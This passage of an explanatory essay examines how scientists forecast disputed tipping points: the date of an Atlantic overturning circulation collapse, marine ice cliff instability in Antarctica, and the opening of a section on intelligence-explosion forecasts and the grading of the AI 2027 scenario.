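| 0.25 | 2σ² | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 5σ² | 0.90 |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Climate scientists call such changes early-warning signals.

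Neither signal is conclusive. If the shocks double in strength, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers just as fast. If the shocks become more persistent, so that one bad year tends to follow another, the autocorrelation rises without a change in λ.

### A date from sea temperatures

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, needed a much longer record than the direct measurements, so they used the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of rotating currents south of Greenland that should cool when the AMOC brings it less heat. They took monthly data from 1870 to 2020, removed the seasonal cycle, and subtracted twice the global change in sea-surface temperature to correct for global warming. Earlier researchers had subtracted that change once, but the Ditlevsens doubled it because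 the gyre region warms more than the global average and because doubling best matched an estimate that the AMOC had weakened by 3 million cubic metres per second between 1957 and 2004.

Measured over 50-year windows, both signals rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there. The Ditlevsens concluded that the AMOC was very probably moving towards a tipping point. To find out when it would arrive, they fitted a second equation, which in slightly rearranged form is

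dX = −[A(X − m)² − r]dt + σdB

Here r is the distance to the threshold, and A and m are constants. As long as r is positive, the circulation has a stable state and recovers from small disturbances at the rate λ = 2√(Ar). When r reaches zero, the stable state disappears. The Ditlevsens assumed that r began to shrink at some date and has shrunk by the same amount every year since. The best fit for that date was 1924. Since λ² is proportional to r, λ² should also fall in a straight line. They worked out λ² from the variance, extended the line and found that it reached zero in 2057.

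A more efficient method, which fits the equation to the whole record at once, gave the same year, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. A summary on Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* said the shutdown could come "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095". This treats the end of the interval as a deadline, although a 95% interval is expected to miss the true date one time in twenty.

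The interval has changed more than once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's first preprint gave 2034–2128. After publication, a reader of their code found an error in the second method, and *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) changed the central estimate to 2065 and the interval to 2037–2109.

The Ditlevsens had obtained the interval by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted equation and re-estimating the date from each. It measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the equation were right. As at Parkfield, the interval leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong. The Ditlevsens acknowledged this and wrote that other mechanisms would increase the uncertainty.

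They also calculate that the variance over a 50-year window gives a reliable signal only from about 60 to about 20 years before the threshold. Earlier than that, the rise is too small to distinguish from chance, and later, a random shock may push the system over the threshold before the window is complete. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse in a fully coupled climate model* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years' warning in a more detailed simulation, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, whereas the sea-temperature record covers 150 years.

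### The mechanism inside the statistics

The Ditlevsens did not assume a particular cause for the collapse, but they did in effect assume a mechanism. Their equation describes one kind of tipping point, called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, and their straight line describes a steady approach to it. The date depends on both assumptions.

Suppose λ has fallen from 1 to 0.25 over 75 years. If λ² falls in a straight line, as the Ditlevsens assumed, it has covered 15/16 of the distance to zero and will reach zero in 5 more years. If λ itself falls in a straight line, it will reach zero in 25 years. If λ is levelling off at 0.2, it will never reach zero. All three curves pass through the same two points, and a short, noisy record may not be enough to choose between them.

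The Ditlevsens had three reasons for their choice. Systems close to a fold behave alike whatever their details, so a forecaster need not know the physics of the ocean. When modellers slowly added fresh water to simulated oceans, the circulation weakened roughly along the curve that the equation predicts. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which determines the gas's warming effect, has also risen almost linearly in the industrial period.

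Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, dispute each of these. Systems with a fold are guaranteed to behave alike only near the threshold, possibly very near it, but the method uses the equation at any distance. The logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration would keep rising linearly only in the most extreme emissions scenario, which assumes no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy. Even in the past, aerosol pollution probably slowed the circulation's weakening for some decades, and meltwater from Greenland has not increased linearly. In a 2023 preprint, Ben-Yami and colleagues also noted that the simulations behind the curve are old and that newer ones don't seem to follow it.

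The fitted equation also implies that the AMOC recovers from a disturbance in about four months, but in climate models the circulation varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. A natural swing that slow can look like a trend towards collapse.

### Other data, other dates

Ben-Yami and colleagues then tried the method on artificial records for which they knew the right answer. It worked better than two alternatives on records generated from the Ditlevsens' own equation. But it also gave a collapse date for each of 10,000 records they generated from a system that cannot tip, with a downward trend and shocks that became more persistent over time.

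The Ditlevsens had taken their equation's close fit to the sea temperatures as support for it. But the equation fitted the records from the system without a tipping point about as well, another case of rival models fitting the same record.

With real data, the dates spread over thousands of years.

| Proxy and data | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsens: worldwide change subtracted once | 2123 (95% interval 2075–2288) |
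| Ditlevsens: subtracted twice | 2065 (2037–2109) |
| Ditlevsens: subtracted three times | 2068 (2037–2101) |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues: the Ditlevsens' proxy, other temperature datasets | From the 2000s to the 3000s |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues: other proxies and datasets | From the 2000s to beyond 4700, or never |

One of the other proxies was the difference in surface temperature between the North and South Atlantic, which researchers use about as widely as the gyre proxy. Ben-Yami and colleagues also ran the method on 200 versions of a single dataset, which the dataset's makers had produced to represent its errors. The predicted collapse dates ranged over several millennia, and for some proxies the method predicted no collapse in almost a quarter of the versions.

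Much of this spread comes from how the makers of each dataset filled its gaps. Sea surface measurements from the nineteenth century are sparse. The dataset that the Ditlevsens used fills empty areas with values close to the average, which makes the early ocean look less variable than it was. Part of the later rise in recorded variance therefore comes from better coverage and is unrelated to the AMOC. Of the datasets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, the one the Ditlevsens used was the only one in which the variance rose over the whole period.

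Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, started from the interval as corrected in 2025. When they accounted for the uncertainties in the equation, the fit, the proxy and the data, the possible collapse dates still extended several millennia into the future.

The Ditlevsens do not appear to have published a reply to either critique. Their correction, published a year after the paper by Ben-Yami and colleagues, dealt only with the code. Their 2023 article had already answered some of the points. They reported that using different proxies changed the date but not the overall trend, argued that their assumptions were few and sound, and held that nobody should ignore such clear indicators when so much is at stake. That last argument is a good reason to cut emissions, but it has no bearing on when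 the collapse will come.

They also proposed trying the method on simulations from advanced climate models, which researchers have since done. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that most 150-year stretches of a simulated record did not give an accurate date for the simulated collapse. This is the most direct test of the method so far, although it uses only one model.

### The same signals without a tipping point

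All of these dates rest on the assumption that a tipping point lies ahead. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) show in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that the signals cannot establish this. They slowly increased the fresh water in two versions of a simple AMOC model. The circulation collapsed in the version with a strong salt feedback and declined smoothly and reversibly in the version with a weak one, but variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both.

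Events outside the system can also produce the signals. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include a giant volcanic eruption in Indonesia. The eruption, rather than an approaching tipping point, caused locally significant rises in autocorrelation over 20% of the Earth's surface and in variance over 24%.

They compare the usual reading of the signals to a mistake about car alarms. A burglary will probably set off an alarm, but an alarm doesn't mean that a burglary is probably in progress, since passing trucks set off alarms too. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if a tipping point is approaching divided by its probability if one is not.

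To show how this works, they supposed that an observer had found an upward trend of moderate strength, which a conventional test would call significant because steady random noise seldom produces one. In their simple model, a trend of that size was about five times as probable without a tipping point as with one, a ratio of 0.191. If experts had also thought the tipping point half as likely as its absence, then

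posterior odds = 0.5 × 0.191 = 0.0955

or a probability of 8.7%. A significant warning would have lowered the estimate from one in three to less than one in ten. Rietkerk and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and warn against drawing any conclusion from them about the real AMOC. The calculation does show that a significance test can't do the work of a likelihood ratio, because it compares the signal with pure chance and leaves out the passing trucks.

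### What ocean models find

Models that simulate the movement of heat and salt provide separate evidence. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes*, climate models agree that the AMOC will weaken until 2100, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that none of the latest generation showed an abrupt collapse this century. The panel has, however, lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium.

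In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), Baker, Bell and colleagues subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse warming or extreme amounts of fresh water. The AMOC weakened in all of them but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and water had to sink elsewhere to replace it. The AMOC could stop only if enough water sank in the Pacific instead, but the Pacific circulation that appeared in almost every model was too weak. In a later correction, they defined a collapse as a flow below 6 million cubic metres per second and called one unlikely this century.

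The end of the century is a somewhat arbitrary place to stop, though. Drijfhout and Rahmstorf (2025) describe simulations in which the northern part of the circulation is heading for a shutdown after 2100. Many climate scientists also suspect that the models make the AMOC too stable, partly because modellers tune them to a historical period in which it did not collapse. If so, the models share a bias, and agreement among 34 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 34 independent sources.

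*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, August 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with any fixed threshold. When carbon dioxide in a climate model rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5°C of warming. When carbon dioxide rose faster, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C. Slow warming gave the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface, and present-day warming is too fast for that.

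If the real ocean behaves like this model, the distance to the threshold depends on how fast people emit carbon dioxide as well as how much. The Ditlevsens assumed a slow approach in which the system stays close to equilibrium, though they mentioned that a faster one might raise the chance of tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that early-warning signals cannot anticipate a collapse caused by the speed of the change. A record without signals would therefore not guarantee safety.

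### Testing the warning and testing the date

The signals can test whether something in the North Atlantic has become less stable. Ben-Yami and colleagues, who are critics of the method, think it has. In earlier work, they used several proxies and allowed for errors in the data, and still found that the recovery rate had fallen significantly. Niklas Boers, a co-author of both critiques, told Science Media Centre Spain in 2023 that the data supported a loss of stability, but that the uncertainties were too great to name the year or even the decade of a collapse.

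It is less clear what has lost stability. The subpolar gyre may have a tipping point of its own, and *Key drivers* reports a probability of about 36%, estimated from the latest models, that it will cool abruptly. Suppose the observed signals had a 90% probability if the AMOC was heading for collapse, 80% if only the gyre was, and 10% if neither was. They would then favour an approaching AMOC collapse over stability by nine to one, but over a collapse of the gyre alone by only nine to eight. Shells of long-lived clams and their relatives also record a loss of stability in the region in the early twentieth century, and no AMOC collapse followed.

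A signal tied to the mechanism might separate these possibilities better. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the amount of fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse. In their view, reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the AMOC is on its way to tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues reply that researchers still need to find out how often the signal appears in simulations without a collapse.

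The date will take much longer to test. The Ditlevsens' corrected results include a 66% interval of 2048 to 2082 as well as the 95% one. If we read these as probabilities and compare the forecast with a rival that expects no collapse before 2110, the evidence from a circulation that keeps running would build up like this:

| No collapse by | Probability under the Ditlevsens' forecast | Odds in favour of the rival |
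|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 0.975 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 2048 | 0.83 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2082 | 0.17 | 6 to 1 |
| 2109 | 0.025 | 40 to 1 |

Even this is optimistic, because the forecast date is the year the AMOC crosses the threshold. A collapse may take a century, so the water could still be flowing north in 2109 even if the Ditlevsens were right.

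## Antarctic ice cliffs: a proposed mechanism nobody has observed

The Ditlevsens used statistics and very little physics to forecast when an ocean circulation would collapse. The disputed forecast for Antarctic ice started instead from a physical mechanism. Two glaciologists described in detail how the ice might collapse, built that description into a computer model, and got far more sea-level rise by 2100 than earlier models had given. Other glaciologists have since observed parts of the process, but nobody has seen it sustain itself, as the forecast requires.

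### How one falling cliff might lead to another

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock far below sea level. Its glaciers flow outward to the grounding line, where the ice begins to float and forms an ice shelf, a plate hundreds of metres thick that holds back the glacier behind it. The whole ice sheet could raise sea level by about 5 metres. Thwaites Glacier alone could raise it by 65 cm, and supplies about 4% of the present rise, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration.

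Marine ice cliff instability is the hypothesis that losing the shelves could start a chain reaction:

1. An ice shelf breaks up, because warm sea water has thinned it from below or because meltwater has filled its cracks and forced them open.
2. The glacier now ends in a bare cliff. Where the ice at the grounding line is more than about 800 m thick, the cliff stands more than 90 m above the water.
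3. The cliff fails under its own weight.
4. The glacier's front is now further inland, where the ice is thicker, so the new cliff is taller and fails too.

Glaciologists call the breaking-off of ice calving, and the front moves at a speed given by

speed of the front = speed of the ice − calving rate

If the ice flows seaward at 2 km a year and calves at 3 km a year, the front retreats by 1 km a year. The retreat can stop by itself, because ice that has lost its support speeds up, which pushes the front forward, and also stretches and thins, which lowers the cliff. A runaway retreat depends on the cliff gaining height, as it moves inland, faster than thinning lowers it.

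Marine ice sheet instability has a similar name but works by flow rather than fracture. Much of the bed under West Antarctica slopes down towards the interior. If the grounding line retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows across the line much faster and drives it further back. This mechanism is far more widely accepted, although it is uncertain whether it is already under way. Gudmundsson, Morlighem and colleagues (2025), in *The stability regimes of Thwaites and Pine Island Glaciers, West Antarctica*, conclude that neither glacier is unstable now, but that Thwaites would begin an irreversible retreat if its grounding line moved back about 75 km. West Antarctica could therefore lose its ice without any cliff instability, and falling cliffs would mainly change how soon that happened.

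### A rule for cliffs

DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, added the mechanism because their model had kept too much ice in past warm periods. Geologists infer from old shorelines and sediments that the sea was then well above its present level, and that Antarctica must have supplied much of the water.

| Warm period | Antarctic share of the rise, from geology | Model without the new processes | Model with them |
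|---|---|---|---|
| Last Interglacial, 130,000 to 115,000 years ago | 3.6–7.4 m | About 1 m | 6–7.5 m |
| Pliocene, about 3 million years ago | About 5–20 m | About 7 m | 11.3 m |

They added two processes at once, the cracking of shelves by meltwater and the failure of cliffs. For cliffs with no meltwater in their cracks and no shelf in front, the rule gives a calving rate c, in metres a year, that depends only on the height h of the cliff above the water:

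c = 0 if h is 80 m or less

c = 150 × (h − 80) if h is between 80 and 100 m

c = 3,000 if h is 100 m or more

A 90-metre cliff therefore loses 1.5 km a year. DeConto and Pollard based the upper height on the strength of ice. They assumed that ice gives way at about 1 megapascal, and a column 100 m tall presses on its base with about 0.9 megapascals. They based the maximum rate on two glaciers that had lost their ice shelves. Jakobshavn in Greenland calved at up to 12 km a year, and Crane on the Antarctic Peninsula calved at about 5 km a year. DeConto and Pollard regarded their maximum of 3 km a year as cautious.

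With these settings and very high greenhouse gas emissions, Antarctica added 77 cm to sea level by 2100. DeConto and Pollard then ran 64 versions of the model, with four values each for the strength of ocean melting, the effect of meltwater on cracks and the maximum calving rate, and kept the versions that reproduced both past sea levels. When they required at least 10 m from Antarctica in the Pliocene, 15 versions passed, with an average of 105 cm for 2100. When they lowered the minimum to 5 m, 29 passed, and the average fell to 64 cm. The projection of more than a metre, which attracted most of the attention, therefore depended on the assumed sea level three million years ago. DeConto and Pollard warned readers to treat the rates of ice loss as possible behaviour, not as predictions.

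### What a run can and cannot test

In a model with this rule, ice cliffs collapse whenever they are tall enough. The model is useful for estimating how much ice Antarctica would lose if the rule were true, but running it repeatedly can't show that the rule is true. Varying the maximum calving rate from 1 to 5 km a year doesn't test the rule either, because every version still assumes that calving depends on cliff height in this way.

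Agreement with past sea levels can be evidence for the rule only if models without it agree less well. Oreskes and colleagues set the same condition for calling a model partly confirmed. By this test, the table above supports the cliffs less than it first appears to, because the old model's 7 m for the Pliocene already lay within the wider geological range. The old model clearly failed only for the Last Interglacial, when the air over Antarctica was too cold to melt much of the surface, and DeConto and Pollard thought that ocean melting had dominated the retreat. The new processes still mattered then, since switching both off in one simulation cut the rise from 6.1 m to 1.1 m. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cliffs from that of the cracking shelves.

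Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019) properly compared model versions with and without cliff failure in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice cliff instability*. Sixteen of the 64 original versions had no cliff failure because their maximum calving rate was zero, but 16 was too few to explore the other settings. They therefore built an emulator, a statistical model that estimates what the original model would produce at settings nobody has run. They used it to generate far more versions, then discarded any that failed to match the Pliocene, the Last Interglacial or the 1992 to 2017 satellite record within a tolerance. All three checks were passed by 55% of the versions with cliff failure and 51% of those without it.

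If we treat these shares as the probability of a match under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.51, or 1.08. A reader who started at 50% would then give cliff instability a 52% chance.

The result is so weak partly because of the tolerances, which Edwards and colleagues set using their own judgement to allow for errors in both the model and the geology. With those tolerances, the Pliocene check excluded nothing. A defender of the mechanism could argue for tighter limits, although geologists' estimates of Pliocene sea level have become less certain and some have fallen. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Soon Will the Seas Rise?*, a 2023 study found that slow movements of the Earth's mantle had lifted ancient Australian shorelines, so the sea that formed them was lower than it had seemed. In any case, when Edwards and colleagues dropped both ancient periods and used only the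 satellite record, their projections hardly changed.

The past therefore says almost nothing about whether the mechanism exists, while the forecast depends on it heavily. With very high emissions, the emulator gave these Antarctic contributions by 2100:

| | Without cliff failure | With cliff failure |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 15 cm | 45 cm |
| Median | 21 cm | 79 cm |
| 90% interval | 9–39 cm | 20–157 cm |
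| Chance of 1 m or more | Negligible | 36% |

### Thwaites without its shelf

Other researchers sought evidence from outside DeConto and Pollard's model. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* (2024), Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues replaced DeConto and Pollard's 2016 rule with one that Crawford and colleagues derived in 2021 from detailed simulations of ice bending and breaking. Under the newer rule, cliffs up to about 135 m high stay standing. Just above that height, calving is slow, but its rate rises steeply as cliffs get taller, with no upper limit.

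Morlighem and colleagues put this rule into three ice-sheet models, removed all the floating ice in front of Thwaites at once, and ran the models for a hundred years without letting the shelf grow back. The front barely moved. The present grounding line sits on a ridge only about 500 m below sea level, so few parts of the new cliff exceeded 135 m. Where the cliff was taller, the ice sped up by as much as 3 km a year, faster than the cliff could calve, and thinned by 100 to 150 m a year.

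In a second experiment, Morlighem and colleagues tested whether the danger lies further inland, where the bed is deeper. They forced the grounding line back by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a basin more than 1,000 m deep, and then removed the shelf. This left long stretches of cliff taller than the limit, but the front retreated only slightly for a year or two and then stopped, because the ice had already thinned during the forced retreat. They had to multiply the calving rate by 25 to start a runaway retreat.

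Several of the modelling choices favoured collapse. A real shelf would probably take longer to break up, giving the ice time to thin, and the model left out mélange, the slurry of icebergs and sea ice that can prop up a cliff. But the rule for cliff failure favours stability. Crawford and colleagues had called it conservative because real ice can bend and break at the same time, which would probably make lower cliffs fail and taller ones fail faster.

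Morlighem and colleagues used a different calving rule with better physics behind it, but it is still an assumption about cliffs that nobody has observed. Their runs, too, show only what follows from the rule, not whether it is correct. The three models agreed, which shows that the result doesn't depend on how each handles flowing ice, but all three used the same calving rule and would share any error in it.

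### Cliffs that are still standing

The 2016 rule can also be tested against cliffs that exist today. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of marine ice cliff instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, tested it on the coast around Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. Several stretches already have cliffs over 80 m high with no ice shelf in front. Under the rule, these should calve at rates from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres a year. North of the Pine Island shelf, the ice behind one such cliff moves at about 1 metre a year, so almost all the calving should show up as retreat. A 90-metre cliff there would have retreated 15 km in a decade. Satellites have recorded no significant change in these fronts in recent decades.

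This is the most direct test of the rule so far, because it compares the rule with observations rather than with another model. Sun and Gudmundsson note that the mismatch may arise because the best available map of ice thickness is badly wrong in these places. DeConto and Pollard's own runs might not have shown the false retreat, because their model divides Antarctica into squares 10 km wide, which may have smoothed such cliffs away. Even then, the rule itself would still conflict with the observations.

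Sun and Gudmundsson then applied the rule in a much more detailed model. The table shows the region's contribution to sea-level rise over 100 years. They present these figures as a comparison of assumptions, not a forecast.

| Assumptions | Rise |
|---|---|
| Fronts fixed, shelves melting as at present | 3 cm |
| All shelves removed continually, no cliff rule | 8 cm |
| Cliff rule, shelves free to form | About 40 cm |
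| Cliff rule, shelves removed once at the start | About 63 cm |
| Cliff rule, shelves removed continually | About 130 cm |

In the last case the whole region lost its ice within about a century, much as in DeConto and Pollard's work. But when Sun and Gudmundsson removed the shelves only once, the fronts of Thwaites and Pine Island retreated for a few years, thinned until their cliffs were below 80 m, and began to advance. Most of the 63 cm came from slow-moving ice elsewhere, where the rule's predictions are already wrong today.

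So the two big glaciers did not go into runaway retreat even under the 2016 rule, with its lower threshold. This supports Morlighem and colleagues, but less strongly than a result from an unconnected team would, because Gudmundsson worked on both studies and his ice-flow model was one of the three used in 2024. The runaway retreat does return if something keeps destroying the ice shelves as fast as they form. Neither study examined whether a warmer atmosphere could do that through meltwater.

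### The evidence in favour

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Larsen B, an ice shelf about the size of Rhode Island that broke up in just over a month in 2002. The glaciers behind it sped up, some of them eightfold. The cliff at the end of one, Crane Glacier, collapsed repeatedly during 2003, and the glacier's front retreated quickly. DeConto told Quanta Magazine that this was "really strong evidence that fracture can outpace flow".

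At Crane Glacier, a shelf broke up, a cliff lost its support, and ice fell off faster than the glacier could replace it, which is strong evidence for the first three steps of the mechanism. The retreat later stopped and the glacier grew back, a recovery examined in a 2023 study that Sun and Gudmundsson cite. DeConto and Pollard had allowed for this outcome, since under their hypothesis a retreat ends when it reaches shallower ground or a shelf forms again. But their critics also expect an episode that begins and ends. Nor can Crane be used to test the calving speed in DeConto and Pollard's rule independently, because they used Crane to set that speed.

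Jakobshavn's ice loss rate of 12 km a year is weaker support for the mechanism than it seems, because Edwards and colleagues point out that it mostly reflects how fast the glacier flows, not how fast its front retreats. *Evidence of marine ice-cliff instability in Pine Island Bay from iceberg-keel plough marks* (2017) interprets grooves that drifting icebergs cut into the seabed as traces of past cliff collapses.

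The most informative observations come from a 2025 preprint, *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, in which Needell, Walker and Bassis collected about 15,000 measurements of cliff height from aircraft and satellites. The average cliff was just over 30 m high in both Antarctica and Greenland, and the tallest were 124 m and 128 m respectively. The scarcity of cliffs above 100 m is consistent with taller ones collapsing. But it doesn't support the idea of a runaway collapse, because hardly anyone disputes that a tall enough cliff will fail.

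Needell and colleagues found 16 glaciers with cliffs above 90 m and could measure calving rates at four of them. Cliffs of about 100 m were calving roughly three times as fast as the 2016 rule predicts. This conflicts with Morlighem and colleagues' rule, under which cliffs of that height would stay standing. Sun and Gudmundsson kept the 2016 maximum of 3 km a year, so their simulations of Thwaites don't test the faster rate. None of the four glaciers went into runaway retreat. As their fronts moved back, the ice behind the tallest cliffs was little thicker, and it thinned quickly. Needell and colleagues add that a cliff of the same height might behave differently if the ice behind it thickened steeply.

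In the two sets of observations, some cliffs over 80 m stand still when the 2016 rule predicts retreat, and others retreat much faster than it predicts. Changing the maximum rate could not fix both errors. Something besides height must govern calving, and Needell and colleagues' measurements point to damage in the ice, the depth of the water and the mélange in front. The rule's error is therefore structural, and running 64 versions of the model could not reveal it.

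This is strong evidence against the rule but weaker evidence against the hypothesis. A better rule might still produce a runaway somewhere, as DeConto believes. In 2021 he and his colleagues kept the mechanism but lowered their estimate to about 35 cm by 2100 with very high emissions. That is within the range of 9 to 39 cm that Edwards and colleagues obtained without any cliff failure, so sea level in 2100 would now be a weak test of the mechanism. The two sides differ mainly over later centuries, because the revised projection still reaches 9 m by 2300.

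### How the IPCC published it

The Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, published in 2021, gave a likely range of sea-level rise for each emissions scenario, meaning a range with at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true figure. The panel based these ranges only on processes it thought it understood reasonably well, so it left out cliff instability. According to Quanta Magazine, the central projections run from half a metre to a metre by 2100, depending on emissions. The panel also described what Morlighem and colleagues quote as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", which includes cliff instability and gives about twice as much rise by 2100 and more than 15 m by 2300.

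Leaving the mechanism out would have amounted to giving it a probability of zero, with no better evidence for that number than for any other. Engineers designing a sea wall to last a century would not have known that a far worse case was under discussion.

The panel could also have given the mechanism a probability and combined the two sets of projections, weighted accordingly. If p is the probability that cliff instability works as the 2016 model assumed, then on Edwards and colleagues' figures, the chance that Antarctica adds a metre or more to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions is about 0.36 × p. That is about 2% if p is 5%, and 18% if p is 50%. The answer depends on p, but no measurement supplied it in 2021, so a published range calculated this way would have made a guess look like a result.

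Keeping the storyline separate was the better choice, because readers could see which part of the forecast depended on the disputed step. But "low-likelihood" is itself a vague probability, and people who must decide how high to build still have to choose a probability themselves, usually with less knowledge than the panel had. The storyline can also remain in use after the evidence for it has weakened. Projections that included the mechanism had come from a single ice-sheet model, as Morlighem and colleagues note, and the calving rule in that model has since failed a test against existing cliffs. A separate storyline is useful only if the panel also revises it, and it would help to state in advance which observations would lead the panel to move the mechanism into the main range or drop it.

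### What the loss of the Thwaites shelf would test

Thwaites may provide such an observation. Its ice shelf was already disintegrating in 2024, according to Morlighem and colleagues. Losing the rest, including the Thwaites Eastern Ice Shelf, would test the calving rules first. Much of the ice at the grounding line stands between 80 and 135 m above the water. Under the 2016 rule, a cliff there should calve at up to 3 km a year, while under Crawford and colleagues' rule it should hardly fail.

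A fast retreat in the first few years would not establish a runaway, because Sun and Gudmundsson's model also produces a fast retreat before the front reverses. The front's behaviour after ten years would be more useful evidence. Suppose that the probability of the front still retreating then is 80% if the instability is real and 10% if it is not. Continued retreat would favour the instability by eight to one, and a front that had stopped would count against it by 4.5 to one (90/20). Defenders could fairly argue that a stopped front should count less heavily, since the glacier now rests on a ridge and the deep basin lies behind it.

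How quickly the shelf breaks up also matters. Larsen B collapsed in weeks and left tall cliffs behind. If the Thwaites shelf breaks up piece by piece over many years, the glacier will speed up and thin as its support weakens, and its cliffs may never grow tall enough to test which rule is right.

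## An intelligence explosion: testing the steps that come first

An intelligence explosion, like a run of collapsing ice cliffs, is a chain reaction in which each step has to set off the next. AI systems would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI systems that sped up the research further, until progress could sustain itself without more people or computer chips. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed every human mind.

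The first step has already happened, since AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The key step would be for each round of improvement to make the next at least as fast. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Many people call the whole process recursive self-improvement, but they don't all mean the same thing. According to two researchers at METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, some writers use the term for any feedback and others only for a process that runs without people. A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be true without showing that the key step has happened.

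### A loop that fades and one that accelerates

Suppose that engineers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that they can train an equally good model with half the computing. The next doubling will take more work, because they have already made the easy improvements. But the better models will also help with that work, so more of it gets done each month. Then

length of next round = length of this round × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in work done per month)

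If each round needs twice as much work as the last, it takes a third longer when the work done per month rises by half, and a third less time when the work done per month triples.

| Round | Output of research rises 1.5-fold per round | Output of research triples per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 5.3 months |
| 4 | 28 months | 3.6 months |
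| 5 | 38 months | 2.4 months |

In the last column, even an endless series of rounds would fit into 36 months. Any real process would run out of something first, but its early rounds would look like those in the table.

Good assumed that machines able to do all the research would be enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that they would not be if ideas became harder to find quickly enough. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with the number of people and chips held fixed, is that the strength of the loop exceeds 1:

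s = r × a × b > 1

Here r is the return to research, or the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Capability is a score on an index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from the results of many tests. The second factor, a, is the proportional rise in research effort produced by one more index point, and b is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The first column of the table corresponds to a strength of about 0.6 and the second to about 1.6.

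A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress faster, because in practice companies keep adding people and chips. Each gain from those outside inputs then brings a further gain of s through the loop, which brings another of s², and so on. In the simplest version of the model, the pace of progress eventually settles at

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

times what it would have been. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace and leaves it there. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a related point, that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work. An acceleration on its own is therefore weak evidence that the loop has passed 1.

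### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario, with dates, of how an intelligence explosion might unfold. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and by the end of the year has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They based the scenario on extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and their own earlier forecasts, according to its introduction, as reprinted in *The AI 2027 Report* (climateerinvest, 2025).

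The year in the title was less of a joint estimate than it looks. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also acknowledges that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but says the team wanted specific hypotheses, even if any particular one was improbable.

That choice made it possible to grade the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each quantity's actual rate of change with the predicted rate.

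| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 1.04 times the predicted pace on one curve, 0.66 times on another |
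| AI's boost to AI research | Well behind |

Coding tasks have two figures because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The slower figure is based on that graph, and the faster one on a typical run of the model behind it.

The authors estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of their fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, and companies publish little about it. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They later raised their overall estimate to about 75%, and then gave a range of 70 to 90%. They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that one was already true when they wrote it. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the spreadsheet behind the grades.

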